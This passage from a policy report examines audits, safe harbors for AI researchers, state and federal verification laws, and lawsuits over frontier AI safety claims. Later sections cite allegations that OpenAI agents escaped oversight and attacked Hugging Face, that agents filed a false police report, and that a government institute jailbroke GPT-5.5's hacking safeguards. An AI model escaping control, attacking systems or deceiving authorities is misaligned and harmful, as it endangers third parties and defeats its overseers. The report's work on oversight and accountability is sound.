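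*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI and found that they regulated developers, not researchers. None had a safe harbor for security research that uses AI, which is related to testing AI models but distinct from it. Some American bills would give immunity to licensed evaluators, but this wouldn't protect an unlicensed graduate student who tests a chatbot on her own initiative.

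Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor that would protect auditors and independent researchers from lawsuits and suspensions, but only if they can show that they followed published rules. A body that oversees AI auditors could help write those rules. Developers can act before any legislation by publishing explicit permission to test for a wide range of harms and promising not to retaliate.

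Invited evaluators can also negotiate protection in their contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that an agreement specify which activities it protects, when the protection ends, and what happens if a court or public authority demands confidential material. Evaluators who don't fear a lawsuit have less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. But negotiating the extra clauses takes time and money, which a small evaluator can spare less easily than a large developer.

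### Who has protection now

By December 2026, protection was clearest for people a developer had invited or selected, and for those who looked for conventional security flaws.

| Person | What the protection covers | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who reports an ordinary security flaw to Anthropic | A promise not to sue | Anthropic alone judges good faith |
| A participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Permission to attack the safeguards against biological misuse | No publication of jailbreaks without consent |
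| An evaluator selected under the EU Code | Testing and publication, without lawsuits or suspension | The developer selects the evaluators |
| An embedded or contracted evaluator | Whatever the contract specifies | Ends where the agreed scope ends |
| A researcher at a company that has adopted HackerOne's AI text | Good-faith tests of that company's own AI systems | No explicit promise about suspensions |
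| An uninvited academic testing OpenAI's models | Possibly "academic model safety research", under the 2024 wording | Unclear scope |
| An uninvited researcher, artist or journalist jailbreaking Claude | No promise that clearly applies | Could lose the account |

Anyone who tests a downloaded open-weight model still has to follow its licence and the criminal law.

The researcher in the poison-gas example would therefore have little assurance of protection from either of the two best-known companies. Anthropic's bounty wouldn't cover her chemistry questions, and she would have to email her results to an address that comes with no stated protection for her or her account. OpenAI's wording from 2024 might cover her because she is an academic, but she would be wise to get that confirmed in writing before starting. Longpre and colleagues once emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated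 research and got no reply.

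## What happens after an adverse finding

Developers sometimes act on outside criticism. Anthropic revised one of its risk reports after METR faulted it in the spring of 2026. But a few examples can't show how often this happens, and in most cases nobody can make a developer respond.

### How often companies respond

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count the responses to adverse findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety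 frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

The 86% figure counts a silent fix as no response, so the share of findings that companies ignored could be lower. Suppose developers had fixed 100 of the 179 problems but publicly credited an evaluator for only 25. The study would still report 86%, although only 44% of the problems were left unfixed. Companies can have innocent reasons for silence, since a detailed description of a fix can help an attacker get around it.

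The sample also leaves out problems that a developer fixed before the evaluator published, as Anthropic did with many of METR's criticisms in 2025. That makes companies look less responsive than they are. But it also leaves out findings that evaluators agreed to keep confidential, and outsiders cannot tell what happened to those.

The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. A developer that says it takes outside findings seriously can point to few documented cases, and readers can't check any undocumented ones. Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and had taken binding action in only one case.

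Even a documented fix may not work, so an evaluator that finds a fault also needs access to the repaired version. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The public had only OpenAI's word that the released product's safeguards were good enough.

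Some fixes are slow because the report never reaches everyone who needs it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and built a tool that can send one report to several developers at once. This should help when a flaw affects many models, but each developer can still ignore the report.

### Whether evaluations matter when nobody has to act

Some campaigners for stricter regulation think that the effort spent on evaluations is largely wasted, or even harmful. They argue that evaluators' plans depend on somebody stopping a dangerous model, yet they know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to block or delay one. They also think a developer should have to show that its model is safe, whereas now it may go ahead until an outsider shows that the model is dangerous. They add that a system card naming three respected testers looks reassuring even if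 the company would have released the model whatever the testers found.

Transformer makes a milder version of this argument. It praises companies for allowing tests before release, but calls the exercise limited if the companies have "no obligation to listen".

Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers can more easily require a test that already exists than one nobody knows how to run. They compare AI to medicines. From 1938, American law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and from 1962 it also required them to show that the drugs worked. Each step built on earlier rules. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because both laws followed drug disasters.

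Illinois's new audit law gives defenders of voluntary testing some support, because it requires auditors to have experience using experts in frontier-model safety. Without years of voluntary testing, there would be very few such experts. Critics can answer that campaigning for a law from the start might have produced one sooner, and no evidence can really settle that.

A body without enforcement powers can still have influence. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can't order an airline or a regulator to change anything. It publishes its recommendations and tracks the replies. By its own count, recipients have adopted about four in five recommendations. However, the board works alongside a regulator that can ground aircraft, so airlines know that ignoring the board could be expensive.

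*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends that evaluators inside AI companies publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that developers respond to their recommendations. A duty to reply would be a small burden on developers, and the public would learn more from a refusal with reasons than from silence. It would help least in the case that most worries the critics, where the finding is serious and acting on it would mean delaying a valuable product.

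### What state laws require

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require an outside audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York legislators passed an audit requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

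Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California followed in September with two laws about auditors.

| Law | What it requires | Of whom | From when | Test of independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 1 January 2028 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on the result |
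| California SB 813 | Criteria and procedures for designating IVOs | A state agency; no developer has to hire an IVO | By 1 January 2028 | No operational or management dependence on the assessed company or control by it, and pay doesn't depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, and rules of conduct | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | No job talks with the company during the audit, and no interest or relationship likely to impair judgement |

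#### An Illinois audit, step by step

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds and secures its models. The developer then hires an auditor and must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

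The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. This is an improvement, because METR had to negotiate a right to disclose such things at Anthropic. Oddly, the attorney general also gets access only to a redacted report under the Act.

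The audit's main weakness is that it compares the developer with its own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for biological risk before every major release, then does so with an easy 20-question quiz. The auditor might object to the quiz but could still find that the company had complied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds. The Act also gives the auditor no power to stop a release.

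The Act covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A frontier model must also contribute, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised attack or serious crime, or escaping control. The Act would not cover a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for 12-year-olds.

A company that breaks its own framework, skips its audit or makes a banned false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated $3 million on computing about every four hours. Bad publicity or the loss of a customer that relied on the audit might worry a large developer more than the fine.

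#### California and Connecticut

SB 813 is entirely voluntary for developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have had a new state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing agency a smaller job. The agency must decide what qualifies an auditor as an IVO and set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

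A developer might still want an IVO's assessment. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit that followed an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit could therefore help a developer's defence. Senator McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it takes effect on 1 January.

AB 1405 is stricter about careers. Its ban on job talks would have applied to the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, if the law had covered that assessment. But the legislature also weakened the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months before or after an audit. In place of that bar, the final version has only the general rule about relationships that impair judgement, which leaves much more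 room for argument. Industry groups had worried that auditing was immature and costly, according to the committee's analysis of *AB 1405* (2025).

Connecticut took a different approach with HB 5222, passed in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot in which the state can choose up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. This keeps companies from writing their own test, though five IVOs can assess only a limited number of systems. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs are feasible, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them.

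### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals would go further than any state. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would make the federal AI testing centre the main body licensing IVOs to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Neither had become law by the autumn.

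The assessments in the FRONTIER bill would check whether developers were mitigating catastrophic risks, which is harder to judge than whether they had followed their own frameworks. Twice-yearly assessments are also better suited to models that change every few months, but they would double the demand for auditors, who are already in short supply. Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, if one is passed and its audit and reporting rules are at least as strict.

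*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with neither the power to penalise companies nor government supervision would be closer to a trade association. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER bill.

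Putting the government in charge of licences wouldn't guarantee independence. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An administration could use licensing decisions to punish an evaluator it disliked or to help a developer it was close to.

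Some American bills would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits. Immunity would help an evaluator publish a critical report without fearing a lawsuit from the developer. But immunity that was too broad would also protect a careless evaluator from lawsuits by people harmed by a model it had wrongly approved. A narrower version could cover honest findings while leaving evaluators liable for reckless or dishonest ones.

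### Which public authorities can enforce a safety claim

Under the Illinois Act, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework, skips an audit or makes a false safety statement. The state's emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for a missing or false disclosure statement, which is a separate filing about matters such as the developer's ownership. California's SB 53 also leaves penalties to the attorney general. A campaign group that believes a developer has broken its framework has to persuade the attorney general to take the case.

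In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with dangerous hacking abilities. The company argued that it needed them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said this one couldn't. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

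Outsiders could make this accusation because SB 53 had made OpenAI's published framework legally binding. They couldn't settle whether it was true, because that depended on an ambiguous sentence and on internal tests of the model's autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which doesn't show whether it investigated.

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. This directly challenges a safety claim about a company's internal practices, the kind that outsiders find hardest to check. The office accuses the company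 of misleading and endangering the public in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court has yet to decide whether that is true.

The complaint's front page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is much older and broader than SB 53. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind, so prosecutors don't have to fit their case into a definition of catastrophic risk. Florida's complaint against OpenAI also uses general consumer law, relying on the state Attorney General's Office's power to enforce a ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

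The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar authority across the United States. It can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. "Our chatbot is safe for children" could easily qualify, but a technical statement about sabotage risk on page 90 of a system card might not, because few customers read it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

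The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers over frontier models. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, test their models itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's largest penalty for one violation. Because these powers are so new, it is hard to tell how firmly the Commission will use them.

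Unlike evaluators, all these authorities can compel evidence. METR and Redwood's investigators had to accept a remit that excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but California's attorney general can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath about that.

A prosecutor's evidence may stay secret for years, however, and a settlement can keep much of it from the public. Prosecutors also need someone to explain the records. Evaluators could do that, and employees can tell investigators what to ask for. The Illinois Act bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general.

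### Whether campaigners and researchers can sue

The Illinois Act states that it creates no private right to sue, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek penalties. Neither law allows citizen suits like those in American environmental law. Campaigners therefore have to use older laws that weren't written for AI.

Four groups did this in November 2026: Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The groups want a court order, not damages. Their complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police, and it cites press coverage for many of them.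 The groups are starting largely with what journalists found out, whereas campaigners in a Clean Water Act case can often start with the company's own pollution readings.

To bring such a case, a private plaintiff in California must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Two decisions of the state's Supreme Court make this requirement easier to meet than it sounds. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), it held that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The doctors' association in that case had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

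A parent who paid for a chatbot because its developer falsely called it safe for children might therefore be able to sue in California. A campaign group whose staff had spent months helping families deal with the consequences might also be able to sue. A researcher who bought a subscription to test a safety claim would have more trouble, since she could hardly argue that she paid because she believed the claim.

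It is less clear whether a private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a safety framework. California courts have often let people base such a claim on a breach of another law, even one that gives them no right to sue. A campaign group could argue that a developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53 and therefore commits an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general alone. Campaign groups cannot rely on this argument until a court rules on it.

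Suing in federal court would be harder still. A group whose only complaint was that a false system card left the public in danger would probably fail the standing test in *Lujan*, because everyone shares the danger and the harm may never occur. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked, has a far more concrete injury. Investors may also be able to sue over false statements that inflated a company's share price, and such suits will matter more if frontier developers sell shares to the public.

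Private plaintiffs can usually obtain internal documents only after filing a lawsuit, and a judge may dismiss the case before they get them. To avoid dismissal, they need enough public evidence to make their accusation plausible without the documents that would prove it.

| Who acts | Can they demand internal records? | What they can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State attorney general | Yes, before suing | Penalties and court orders |
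| FTC | Yes, before suing | Orders, with penalties mainly for breaking them |
| EU AI Office | Yes, and it can test models | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of a model |
| Customer or campaign group in California | Usually only once a lawsuit is under way | Court orders, and sometimes money back for customers |
| Third-party evaluator | No, only what its agreement allows | A published finding, subject to that agreement |

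### The dispute over verification organisations

Supporters of licensed verification argue that AI should get the scrutiny that other important industries already accept. Miles Brundage and colleagues observe that AI has less rigorous outside checks than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Brundage now leads AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing that endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

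An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER bill predicts that licensing will create an auditing profession. Most experts on frontier safety now work for the developers, and steady demand for audits would give more of them a career elsewhere. Insurers could then use the audits to set premiums. This might partly counter the pressure on auditors to be lenient, because an insurer that has to pay for an accident wants an accurate report. This check would work less well for the worst disasters, whose costs could exceed what any insurer can pay.

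Kalkar and colleagues support IVOs too, but worry that "momentum is outpacing design". They think the system could end up serving the companies it checks, particularly if verification comes to mean embedding evaluators on terms the developer sets. They also object to the narrow focus on frontier models and catastrophes. One customer might use a model to draft emails and another might use it to reject job applicants, and only the second use may need an outside assessment. They want each finding to apply to a particular version and use, so that a company can't present one favourable result as approval of its whole brand. Two of the four work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI, so they could benefit from a broader market for evaluations.

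Some critics in Curi's report worry about capture by the effective altruism movement rather than by the industry. Licensing could bring in new evaluators or let officials pick those whose politics they prefer.

Support from developers is hard to interpret. The NYU centre reports that Illinois faced fierce lobbying from the technology industry, but not from Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies may sincerely want outside checks, but they can also afford audits more easily than a smaller rival just above the $500 million threshold, and both already have evaluators they know.

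Judging by other industries, the sceptics have the stronger case against the present state laws. In Illinois, the developer will choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm the next year. Factories in Gujarat had the same powers before the experiment there, and false readings were common. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted pooled funding, random assignment or repeat checks. Supporters can fairly reply that an imperfect audit may be better than none, and that a state can tighten the rules once there are enough auditors.

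The first Illinois audits will make the argument easier to judge. If a few firms approve every developer while outside readers keep finding broken commitments, developers have probably captured the audit market. A developer replacing its auditor straight after a critical report would be another warning sign. American public companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one, but the Illinois Act has no such rule.
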